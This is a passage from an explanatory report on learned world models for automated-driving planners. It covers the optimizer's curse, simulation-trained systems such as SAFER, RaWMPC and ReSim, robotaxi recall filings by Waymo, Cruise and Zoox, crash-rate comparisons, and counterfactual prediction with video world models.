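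Ordinary tests may miss the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* (2026) took recorded moments in the MetaDrive simulator and worked out what would have happened if a planner had chosen other manoeuvres. A model trained only on positive examples had a very low error on held-out data but still classified many unsafe manoeuvres as safe. Adding explicit safety rules to the training substantially reduced these mistakes.

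### Staying close to the data

The simplest remedy is to penalise candidates that differ from recorded driving. In the van example with twenty rare manoeuvres, subtracting 2 points from the score of each one cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 97% to about 3%. But the penalty also rejects most good rare manoeuvres. One truly worth 2, twice as much as waiting, would be chosen only 16% of the time.

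Several systems use a mild form of this remedy. WoTE adds a small imitation score to its predicted consequences. SAFER always includes an imitation network's plan among its candidates, so the best candidate scores at least as well as that plan. This holds only for the predicted score, so an overrated candidate can still be chosen over a sound imitation plan.

### Penalising uncertainty

Engineers can instead try to detect where the model is unreliable. They train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the data are thin. The planner then penalizes actions on which the networks disagree. This takes extra computation, and it can't detect an error that all the networks share. In the pulling-out example, every network trained on the logs would make the same wrong prediction that about 80%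 of drivers give way.

The penalty can also make driving more dangerous. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), penalising uncertainty about the next state raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The model was most uncertain in open space and more certain near walls and other boundaries, so the penalty steered the planner out of open space and into narrow corridors. The correlation between uncertainty and actual risk was below 0.15.

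Replacing the penalty with signals based on real outcomes lowered the collision rate to between 1% and 14%, with the same world model and planner. The three signals were the smallest distance measured by lidar, time to collision, and a predictor trained on earlier collisions. By contrast, *Learning from World Feedback* found that planning worked about equally well with four world models whose prediction errors differed by a factor of two.

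These figures come from one kind of environment, and the paper acknowledges that in another the penalty could shift the planner towards safer places. It recommends checking on held-out data whether a risk signal is associated with collisions before a planner uses it. The optimizer's curse arises from uncertainty about the score, and penalizing that uncertainty might also have different effects from penalizing uncertainty about the next state.

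### Looking less far ahead

Errors usually grow as a rollout continues, so another remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from observed states. However, the planner can then miss later consequences. SAFER simulates only 1.6 seconds. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car would still be 51 metres away at that point, so the planner could not distinguish a good turn from a bad one.

SAFER therefore adds an estimate of how good the final state is, which it learned from an expert driver's estimates. This lets the planner account for consequences beyond 1.6 seconds. But the estimate is another learned prediction, so the search can exploit its errors too.

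### Letting other drivers fail

SAFER's main remedy is to widen the coverage with failures that somebody else has made in simulation. Its training data for the simulator CARLA contain 22 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 613 hours of driving, from three sources:

- An expert drove 10 million steps without interference. The expert is Roach, an existing driving agent trained by reinforcement learning.
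- Thirteen half-trained versions of a similar agent drove another 10 million steps, with random noise added to some of their actions. They made the mistakes of drivers at various levels of skill, such as late braking and running red lights.
- The expert drove 2 million steps with noise and staged mistakes. In one kind of mistake, the car held the brake for 3 to 8 seconds when it should have moved off. In the other, it kept its throttle for 0.5 to 1 second when it should have braked, but only if the expert could still have stopped in time afterwards.

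The simulator kept running after each mistake until the drive ended, so the data include the consequences, among them 30,566 collisions. At every step the expert also recorded what it would have done and how good it judged the situation. The world model learns the consequences from the drives, and an imitation network uses the expert's labels to learn how to recover.

The expert itself had 1,669 collisions in 278 hours of undisturbed driving, about one every ten minutes. Someone also has to think of the mistakes to stage. The first version of the data contained relatively few collisions with pedestrians, and Qu and colleagues later added 6.5 million steps, many of them with pedestrians walking into the car's path.

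On the road, SAFER makes a new plan every tenth of a second. It compares 135 candidate sequences of steering and acceleration commands: 128 random variations on the previous plan, the imitation network's plan, and six variations on the network's plan. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next 16 steps in a single pass. The score is the predicted reward plus the estimated value of the final state, minus 50 times the average predicted probability of a collision. The planner then shifts its sampling towards the 16 best candidates, scores another 135, and executes the first action of a weighted average of the best. The whole process takes 22 milliseconds on one graphics card.

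Finally, the planner drives for another 28 hours in simulation, and the model learns from what happens. This reduces the error on the candidates that the planner tends to choose, which is one of the two errors in the second proposition.

In CARLA, SAFER's input is a privileged overhead view rather than camera images. The simulator draws this view from the true positions of the road, vehicles and pedestrians, so it contains no perception errors. The view covers about 30 metres ahead of the car, so the oncoming car in the left-turn example would appear in it only two seconds before reaching the junction.

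### What the search contributed

Qu and colleagues tested each part on 76 CARLA routes, driven three times each. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision (%) | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 0.65 | 38.6 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
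| Search without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Search with the collision penalty | 0.70 | 50.4 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| The same, after learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 57.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| The same, retrained with the added data | 0.80 | 61.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Searching the world model without the collision penalty brought no significant gain over copying the expert. The car got further along its routes but ran more than four times as many red lights. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, although the experiment doesn't separate the curse from other weaknesses of the predicted reward. Adding the collision penalty and learning from the planner's own driving each brought a significant gain. The last step made the car safer, but the car also completed less of each route, so the rise in its driving score was not significant.

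Training the planner on its own driving raised its driving score in the towns where it had practised, but not in the two towns that had supplied no training data. The gain also depended on updating the predicted rewards and collision risks along with the model of how the scene changes. Updating only the scene model raised the score by 0.02, which was not significant.

Qu and colleagues also trained four existing methods on the same data. DreamerV3, which trains a driving policy inside its world model and does no search while driving, scored 0.82 against SAFER's 0.80, which was not a significant difference. DreamerV3 hit fewer pedestrians (1.1 per 100 km against 5.5), while SAFER earned more reward per step and hit slightly fewer vehicles. TD-MPC2, which does search a learned model, scored only 0.43. Training on data with many failures can therefore produce a good driver without search while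 driving, and adding search doesn't guarantee one.

The second test used 100 recorded traffic scenes in MetaDrive, first with the original traffic and then with an added car whose path was designed to cause a collision. SAFER earned the highest reward in both versions, 53.4 and 49.0, but led by only 0.1 with the added car. It got further than CurricuVLM, a method that trains on generated dangerous scenes, but crashed more often, with crash rates of 18.6% versus 16.0% in the original traffic and 31.4% versus 25.1% with the added car.

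### Changes and crashes it could foresee

A planner can choose well between imagined futures only if those futures contain the events that matter. To check whether SAFER's do, Qu and colleagues trained a small network to read traffic lights and nearby road users from SAFER's predicted latents. They compared its output for 1.6 seconds ahead with the recording, and with a forecast that nothing would change.

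The two did about equally well at random moments, because little changes in 1.6 seconds. The next table covers only moments when something did change, with 150 per row.

| What changed | Correct, world model (%) | Correct, assuming no change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 76.7 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrian near the car's path | 56.7 | 51.3 |
| Vehicle ahead | 49.3 | 30.0 |

The model predicted many traffic light changes but barely beat the simple forecast for pedestrians, with a difference of 8 of the 150 moments.

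Even the result for lights may be inflated. The test scenes came from the training data, and the model also received the driver's next 16 actions. A driver who releases the brake one second from now has probably seen the light turn green, so the actions can reveal the light's color, much like the leak that Tang and colleagues found in Trajectron++. If the model relies on this, it might predict a green light whenever a candidate plan has the car move off. That would help explain why the planner ran red lights, though the training data also include about 10,000 red-light violations, which should teach the model that cars sometimes move on red. Qu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

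The collision predictor did much better on recorded crashes than on SAFER's own. From one second before impact, it gave a probability above one half in at least 95% of the recorded crashes, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from safe drives. In the final system's test drives, its predicted probability reached one half during the last 1.6 seconds in only 2 of 47 collisions with vehicles and 1 of 20 with pedestrians.

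Selection probably explains much of this difference. The planner avoids plans that the predictor marks as dangerous, so most of the crashes that still happen are ones the predictor missed. A low predicted risk is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is safe when the planner chose the plan for its low predicted risk. Testing the predictor on other drivers' crashes can't reveal this, because those drivers didn't use it to choose their actions.

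### Seeking out danger in simulation

SAFER learns from other drivers' failures and an expert's corrections. *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RaWMPC, that causes the failures itself and uses no expert actions. RaWMPC takes camera images and learns by driving in a simulator. It generates 50 action sequences at a time and ranks them by predicted cost, which combines lack of progress with the probability of collisions and traffic violations. It then executes either a random sequence, one of the five worst, or one of the five best. During training, the share of random choices falls from 100% to zero, while the share chosen from the five worst rises to 30%.

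The bad sequences provide examples of crashes, which the logs lack. The good ones matter at least as much for the optimizer's curse, because executing them reveals which plans the model overrates. After this training, a second network learns to propose low-cost sequences. RaWMPC compares only ten of them while driving, which leaves fewer chances for it to choose an overrated one.

On Bench2Drive, the benchmark of short CARLA routes, RaWMPC completed 70.5% of routes successfully, compared with 69.1% for the best imitation system in the comparison. On NAVSIM it scored 91.3. Without any recorded drives to start from, it reached 69.6% on Bench2Drive and 90.5 on NAVSIM.

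Crashing in simulation doesn't prepare the system for every condition. When Sun and colleagues trained it only in sunny weather and tested it in rain, its driving score was 41.4, compared with 53.7 when its training included rain. It still beat the other systems they tested under the same conditions, the best of which scored 33.5.

### Adding simulated crashes to real video

A system trained entirely in simulation has to cope with real images later, so *ReSim* combines real and simulated driving. It trains a general video generator on about 4 million clips of real driving from the internet, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, and 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA, about half of which are hazardous. In the hazardous clips, an expert program drives for one second, then the car turns off course, forces a lane change or, with its brakes disabled, accelerates into the vehicle ahead. The model learns what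 roads look like from the real clips and what bad driving leads to from the simulated ones.

Training on the simulated CARLA clips also helped the model follow ordinary driving more accurately. On recorded drives from a dataset it hadn't trained on, the motion in its videos differed from the requested trajectory by 0.86 metres, compared with 1.18 metres without the clips.

To use the videos for planning, Yang, Chitta and colleagues trained a second network on CARLA to estimate how good the driving in a video is. They then took 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two existing planners failed and the other succeeded, and used the predicted videos to choose between their plans. Each planner alone averaged about 47 on the PDM score, and always choosing the better plan would give 94.2. Choosing with ReSim gave 74.1, compared with 69.7 when it was trained without the CARLA clips. Averaging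 the two plans without a world model gave 66.8.

The simulated failures thus helped the model recognise bad plans in real scenes, though it still missed almost half of the possible gain. The test had only two candidates per scene, so it shows little about how ReSim would perform in a search over hundreds. Such a search isn't practical yet, because generating one four-second video takes two minutes on a data-centre graphics card. ReSim also sometimes lets a car pass through a roadside barrier, which in a search would make an impossible route look attractive.

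## Crashes and recalls in which the model of the road was wrong or incomplete

SAFER could learn from 30,566 collisions because they all happened in a simulator. Robotaxis on public roads have far fewer, and operators must describe some of them in writing. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so a "recall" is usually a software update, which the company has often finished before the report appears.

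Waymo, Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company) and Zoox (Amazon's) have all filed recall reports for errors of this kind. In some cases the software mispredicted how another vehicle would move. In others it failed to detect something on the road, or detected a hazard but gave it too little weight.

### Vehicles that moved differently from the forecast

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted how vehicles towed in this way would move. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The recall covered 444 vehicles,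 and Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024.

Waymo doesn't say what the software wrongly predicted. It may have expected the pickup to move in the direction it was pointing. The bicycle equation assumes this, and vehicles on their own wheels nearly always move this way. The second collision shows a weakness of fleets. Every car runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next probably will too.

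A Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus on 23 March 2023. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a hinge, and as it pulled out from a stop, the rear section hid the front one from the car. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, although the bus was already slowing down, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in April, covers 300 vehicles. A January software release had introduced the fault, and Cruise corrected it two days after the crash. A simpler forecast based only on the visible rear section would probably have detected the braking sooner.

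Cruise's 2022 recall concerns a crash on 3 June, when a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, but the other vehicle went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car.

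The forecast was reasonable in general, because most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, but the vehicle's speed made it less plausible. Taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning.

The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that police considered the other driver mostly at fault and that the crash was the only such incident in 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 22,000 turns to one in about 5 million.

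Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its robotaxis, which was unoccupied, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April. No one was injured. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi then planned its path around a movement that didn't happen and couldn't correct the plan in time.

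Zoox found that this occurred only above 40 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. Frequent replanning corrects a bad forecast only while the car still has room to act on the new one. A plan that let the car respond safely to either possibility, like the contingency plans that Rhinehart and colleagues tested, would depend less on a correct forecast.

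### Closed lanes and a hidden child

The failures above all involved a vehicle that the software had detected. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp closure signs they didn't recognise and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars became aware of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area of active construction.

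A planner can't avoid a consequence that its world model leaves out. If the map and the perception system show a closed lane as open, every candidate trajectory through it appears to stay on the road and make good progress. Comparing 1,024 candidates instead of 15 doesn't help, because the planner evaluates all of them against the same incomplete scene.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

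New incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May ones, a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) points out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). On 5 November, according to the DMV, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The order took effect on 11 November.

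Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) counts at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. He adds that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days after a further software change on 6 November. The DMV dates an entry by three cars to 5 November, so either one of the dates is wrong or there were two such incidents.

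Sensors that work perfectly can still miss a road user who is hidden from view. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. The child was presumably hidden until the last moment, but it was school drop-off time, and there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. A planner that simulates only the road users it has detected would simulate a future with nobody behind the SUV. To slow down early enough, it needs a world model in which somebody might be there.

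### Hazards that the software detected and underrated

For the seven Bay Area entries, Waymo's report cites "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as well as missed cones. Some of the cars may therefore have detected the closure and still driven into it because the software gave more weight to avoiding something else.

The flooding recall is a clearer case. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. A car that does this can lose control.

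A planner could get this wrong even with a good forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software estimates a 30% chance that the water is too deep. Stopping on a fast road has a 2% chance of causing a rear-end collision, which the planner counts as a loss of 100, so stopping has an expected loss of 2. If the planner counts getting stuck in deep water as a loss of 5, driving on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the car drives on. If it counts getting stuck as a loss of 50, driving on has an expected loss of 15, and the car stops.

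The planner makes the same forecast in both cases, so a bad forecast doesn't explain the wrong choice. In Pearl's notation, the planner could estimate P(outcome | do(drive on)) exactly and still choose badly, because that probability doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. Correcting the choice requires changing the weights in the scoring rule, since a better world model would lead to the same decision.

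The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart from outside the car. A planner that gave the water only a 3% chance of being too deep, and counted that as a loss of 50, would also get an expected loss of 1.5 and drive on, but its error would be a failure to foresee the danger. Waymo publishes no probabilities or weights, so its statement that the car detected the water shows only that perception worked.

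Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, and then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the software's features for not blocking priority vehicles, including buses, had not previously caused this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

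The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its engineers updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo's description of the remedy mentions this priority but not a reversal of the change in prediction. This makes sense, because a car that stays stopped whatever the bus driver seems to want doesn't need a correct prediction.

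Between 26 August and 5 December 2025, Zoox counted 62 cases in which its robotaxis crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection, and some of them stopped in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), covering 332 vehicles, lists three causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Software expects a double-parked van to stay where it is and a van in a queue to move, so the wrong label can change which way around the van the software rates best. Zoox needed two software updates to deal with the causes it had found.

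### A collision that the software misread

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward.

Cruise's software had a separate part that detected collisions and could then make the car pull over or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in November, explains that this part classified the impact as coming from the side. Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact because it clears the lane, but with a person on the ground in front of the car, it was more dangerous than staying where it was.

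This error was about what had already happened, so a better forecast of traffic wouldn't have corrected it. Every simulated future starts from an estimate of the present scene, and if that estimate leaves out the person under the car, she will be missing from every simulation.

The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this fault. At that rate, 2 to 20 such collisions would happen over 200 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven more than that without a driver.

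Zoox had a similar problem with less serious results. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, Zoox explains that the software could lose track of a person lying right next to a stationary or very slow car.

### What is left when the planner is wrong

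Developers expect the planner to fail sometimes, so they add fallbacks outside it, including safety checks that can override the plan, such as PDM-Closed's emergency brake, Waymo's verification layer or Cruise's reflexive planner. In the left-turn crash, the reflexive planner relied on the same wrong prediction of what the oncoming vehicle would do, and its braking left the car in that vehicle's way. A check adds the most protection when it uses different information from the planner, such as physical limits and geometry, which hold whatever the other driver intends. But even a separate check won't keep a car out of a closed lane if the check doesn't recognise the cones.

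Stopping is the simplest fallback and would have been right for the Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian, but it is wrong in the middle of a junction or on a fast road with traffic behind. Braking too readily can also be dangerous. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind, and reports eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related.

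Remote staff can help a car that is stuck, and Waymo's June remedy gives them more ability to help when a car enters a freeway construction zone. Zoox has a system, separate from the driving software, that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but Zoox doesn't specify whether it registered the scooter. Remote help suits slow problems better than fast ones, because a person may need more than ten seconds to understand the scene and respond, and a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers about 290 metres in ten seconds.

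The companies relied most on restricted operation, which means keeping the cars out of conditions they handle badly.

| Event | Restriction | Software update |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left-turn collision, 3 June 2022 | No such left turns, smaller service area | Released on 6 July 2022 |
| Cruise, pedestrian dragged, 2 October 2023 | Driverless fleet paused on 26 October | Only in supervised test cars by 2 November |
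| Zoox, driveway collision, 8 April 2025 | Driverless fleet paused; from 10 April, only routes above 40 mph excluded | Complete on 17 April 2025 |
| Waymo, flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Limits by weather and location from the same day | Final remedy still in development on 6 May |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 18 May 2026 | Freeway driving restricted after a meeting on 19 May | Complete on 29 June 2026 |

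A restriction can take effect within hours because the company needs to know only where the software failed, not why, but riders lose service. SFist (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, a day after it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods.

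Restrictions keep a fleet within its coverage, as short rollouts and penalties for unusual actions do for a planner. But they also depend on people recognising where that coverage ends, and every restriction in the table followed an incident.

### What the filings leave out

The companies write these reports themselves, and most are only a few pages long. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Zoox filled in. Waymo left it empty or marked it as not reported in all five of its reports described here, though it sometimes explained the cause elsewhere on the form.

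The fifth of those reports, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, and no one was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. The report doesn't disclose whether the cars missed the barriers or detected them and drove on, so the case can't be grouped with either the closed ramps or the flood.

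Companies can also disclose details late. In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June 2026, Waymo promised that the construction-zone remedy would "enhance" the cars' performance. It didn't mention the change in priorities until the version of 2 July. Companies sometimes dispute the defect they are reporting. Cruise filed its 2024 recall to close an NHTSA investigation but stated that it did not agree with the agency's conclusion.

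In some filings the company states what the software predicted, as Cruise did for the speeding vehicle and the bus, but no filing gives the probabilities behind a forecast or shows how the planner scored its options. The filings also don't specify whether the planner made a separate forecast for each candidate trajectory, so they can't show whether any crash happened because the planner ignored how its own move would affect another driver. Sorting the cases by what failed therefore relies on a sentence or two from a company with an interest in how the failure is described.

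The number of recalls is also a poor measure of safety. Two minor collisions with the same pickup led to a recall, while the collision with the child in Santa Monica led first to an investigation. A company that monitors its fleet closely will find more problems to report.

### Crash rates

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it defended itself by citing its overall record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A ratio that large is unlikely to be due to luck, and it means that cars with a serious software fault can still have a much lower rate of injuries than human drivers.

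The figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on what the company compares. Many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police, while robotaxi operators have to report theirs to NHTSA, which tends to make robotaxis look worse. Restricted operation tends to make them look better. When Waymo suspends service in a storm, for example, human drivers are still on the road. A fair comparison needs human miles from the same streets in the same conditions.

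The total also combines miles driven by different versions of the software. One release introduced the school bus fault, so the millions of miles driven by earlier releases could not have revealed it. The service added freeways only recently, and a low rate of pedestrian injuries on city streets is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive through construction zones at 65 mph.

Even 200 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average only two or three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe could easily record the same number by chance.

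Waymo said the recent construction-zone entries on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they do not count toward its crash rate. The California DMV banned the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven among construction workers, vehicles and equipment.

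## How far simulation can say what would have happened in a past drive

Five days after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, Waymo stated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. No experiment can check this, because nobody can repeat the same collision with a different driver. The statement is about what would have happened in one past event, whose outcome is known, if a human had been driving, so it belongs on the counterfactual rung of the ladder of causation.

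### Inferring, replacing, predicting

Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden state of the episode from everything observed, including how it ended.
2. Action: replace the action that was taken with the alternative.
3. Prediction: run the model forward from the inferred state under the new action.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply the recipe to driving video. In their main example, the ego car approaches a junction and a red car emerges from a side street. They ask what the camera would have recorded if the ego car had accelerated. Their notation has five parts:

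- H is the shared history, meaning the video and the ego car's motion before the two versions of events part. The red car hasn't emerged yet.
- a′ is the alternative trajectory, here the one that accelerates.
- F⁺ is the rest of the recording, in which the red car comes out.
- Y is the video that follows the history, and Y_a′ is the video that would have followed if the ego car had driven a′ in this episode.
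- w is the state of the world, including things the camera hasn't seen, such as a red car around the corner with a driver about to pull out.

A driving world model takes the history and an action and returns p(Y | H, a′), which Zhang and colleagues call the direct prediction. The counterfactual is p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺). Both are averages over the possible states of the world:

p(Y | H, a′) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H)

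p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H, F⁺)

The two formulas use the same model of consequences and differ only in the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is about to pull out at one in ten such junctions, and that accelerating in front of it leads to a collision 40% of the time. The direct prediction gives a 4% chance of a collision. Once the recording shows the red car pulling out, the chance is 40%, and if the recording also shows when it pulled out and how fast, the chance is close to 0 or 100%. The 4% figure was right for a driver approaching the junction, but an investigator who still gives it after seeing the recording is ignoring evidence.

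The direct prediction can also differ from the effect of imposing a′. Zhang and colleagues note that the two are equal only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the history. Drivers who accelerate past a side street have often seen that it is clear, which the history may not show, so the prediction is confounded in the same way as with the friendly nod.

### A test with matched replays

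A real log records only one outcome, so it can't be used to check a counterfactual. Zhang and colleagues instead ran the same scripted scene three times in the CARLA simulator. In the first run, the ego car drives normally and an event happens, such as a car emerging or cutting in. In the second, the ego car drives the alternative trajectory and the event happens exactly as before, which gives the true counterfactual, P. In the third, the ego car drives the alternative trajectory and the event never happens, which gives what they call the null reference, U.

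The 186 cases come from 72 starting set-ups in three CARLA towns. Each case has 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. The alternative action multiplies the ego car's movement per frame by 1.6 (accelerate), 0.4 (brake) or 0 (stop immediately), always along the recorded path.

To score a predicted video, they measured its similarity to P and to U with an image-recognition network. The recovered fraction rescales the difference Δ between these two similarities:

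Rec = [Δ(prediction) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)]

A video identical to U scores 0, one identical to P scores 1, and one equally similar to both scores 0.5. For example, if the similarity between P and U is 0.80, then Δ(P) is 0.20 and Δ(U) is −0.20. A prediction with a similarity of 0.82 to P and 0.90 to U has a Δ of −0.08, so it scores 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, which means it looks more like U, the video in which nothing happened.

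Zhang and colleagues tested two published video models. Vista generates video by removing noise, and DrivingWorld predicts image tokens one after another. Each model first predicted directly from the history and the alternative trajectory. Then they gave it the recorded continuation as well, without retraining it. A depth-estimation network turned each recorded frame into coloured points in space, and software redrew those points from where the camera would have been on the alternative trajectory. The video model filled in the areas that the recording didn't cover.

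| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street (60 cases) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in (45) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes (81) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

A second image network gave the same pattern. The gain is smallest in the braking cases. Zhang and colleagues treat these cases as a confounded control because a car already in view looks larger when the ego car accelerates, whether or not the other car brakes.

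Vista and DrivingWorld may be good models despite their low direct scores. In the side-street cases, the history doesn't reveal the event, so even a perfect forecaster would usually leave the red car out. The low scores show that forecasting accurately is different from answering an investigator's question.

The higher scores also don't show that the models can reason back from an outcome. Pasting the redrawn pixels over the direct prediction already gave scores of 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The world models made the video look better but did almost nothing to help recover the event. Passing the whole picture through DrivingWorld cut the score to 0.52, and the score recovered only when the software put the redrawn pixels back.

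The recovered fraction also detects that a car emerged, but hardly whether it was the right car. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a frame from a different case with the same kind of event, Vista still scored 0.62 and DrivingWorld 0.64, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the right frame. A separate measure of visual distance did tell the frames apart. For Vista, it was 0.564 with the wrong frame and 0.225 with the right one.

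The study covers one second of scripted traffic in simulated images, and CARLA's graphics were new to both models. Zhang and colleagues chose the short horizon because drivers take about a second to react, so other road users' recorded behaviour is still a fair guide to what they would have done, but not over longer periods. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car keeps walking because that is what the pedestrian did in the recording. NAVSIM's replayed traffic has the same flaw.

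### What developers claim for their world models

Zhang and colleagues quote the claims that prompted their study. Vista's developers credited it with a "counterfactual reasoning ability", and Drive-WM's developers wrote that it "can generate counterfactual events". Both models show what might follow an unusual manoeuvre, given the recent past, which is direct prediction by the formulas above.

Waymo (2026) made a stronger claim in February for the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for simulated drives. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can steer the simulated car, rearrange the road and the other road users, or change the weather with a written prompt. Waymo says this allows "what if" tests, such as whether its car could safely have driven on where it yielded, and it shows past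 drives re-simulated along a completely new route.

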